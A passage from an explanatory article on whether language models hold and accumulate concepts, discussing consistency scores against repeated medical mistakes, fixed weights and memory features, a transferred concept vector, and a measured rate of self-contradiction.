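Answers can agree and still be wrong, as they would if a model told every user that pythons are venomous. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had identified. The more consistent models tended to make more of these mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model made mistakes involving it.

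### Can a model build up a concept over many conversations?

A more sweeping argument is that a language model cannot accumulate a concept at all. On this view, a text about a concept is like one image from a medical scanner, which shows a single slice of the body. A person who reads and talks about pythons for years combines many slices into a whole. A model may interpret each text accurately, but what it writes does not change its weights, so the next conversation starts without it. Even if someone collected the model's separate outputs about one concept, they would not fit together, because each came from a different context, as if the scanner had used different settings each time.

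The first half is correct for a model with fixed weights. If a user and a model work out why a particular snake won't eat, that work is not available in the next conversation unless an application carries it over as text. Memory features do this. They can put notes from several old conversations into one context, where the model can combine them, though imperfectly.

The second half of the argument leaves out the model's weights, which are the same in every conversation and so provide at least some of the supposedly missing common settings. Dumas and colleagues took a vector for "book" from translation prompts and got the model to use it in a prompt about a lemon, which would hardly work if each context had its own unrelated system. Training is also a form of accumulation, since the model learns from a huge number of texts about snakes and about programming before any conversation begins.

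The argument also lacks measurements of how often separate outputs contradict each other. In a 2025 test by Mancoridis and colleagues, a model's judgement conflicted with its own earlier output about one time in nine. That is too often for a reliable reference work, but far less often than one would expect if separate conversations had nothing in common.
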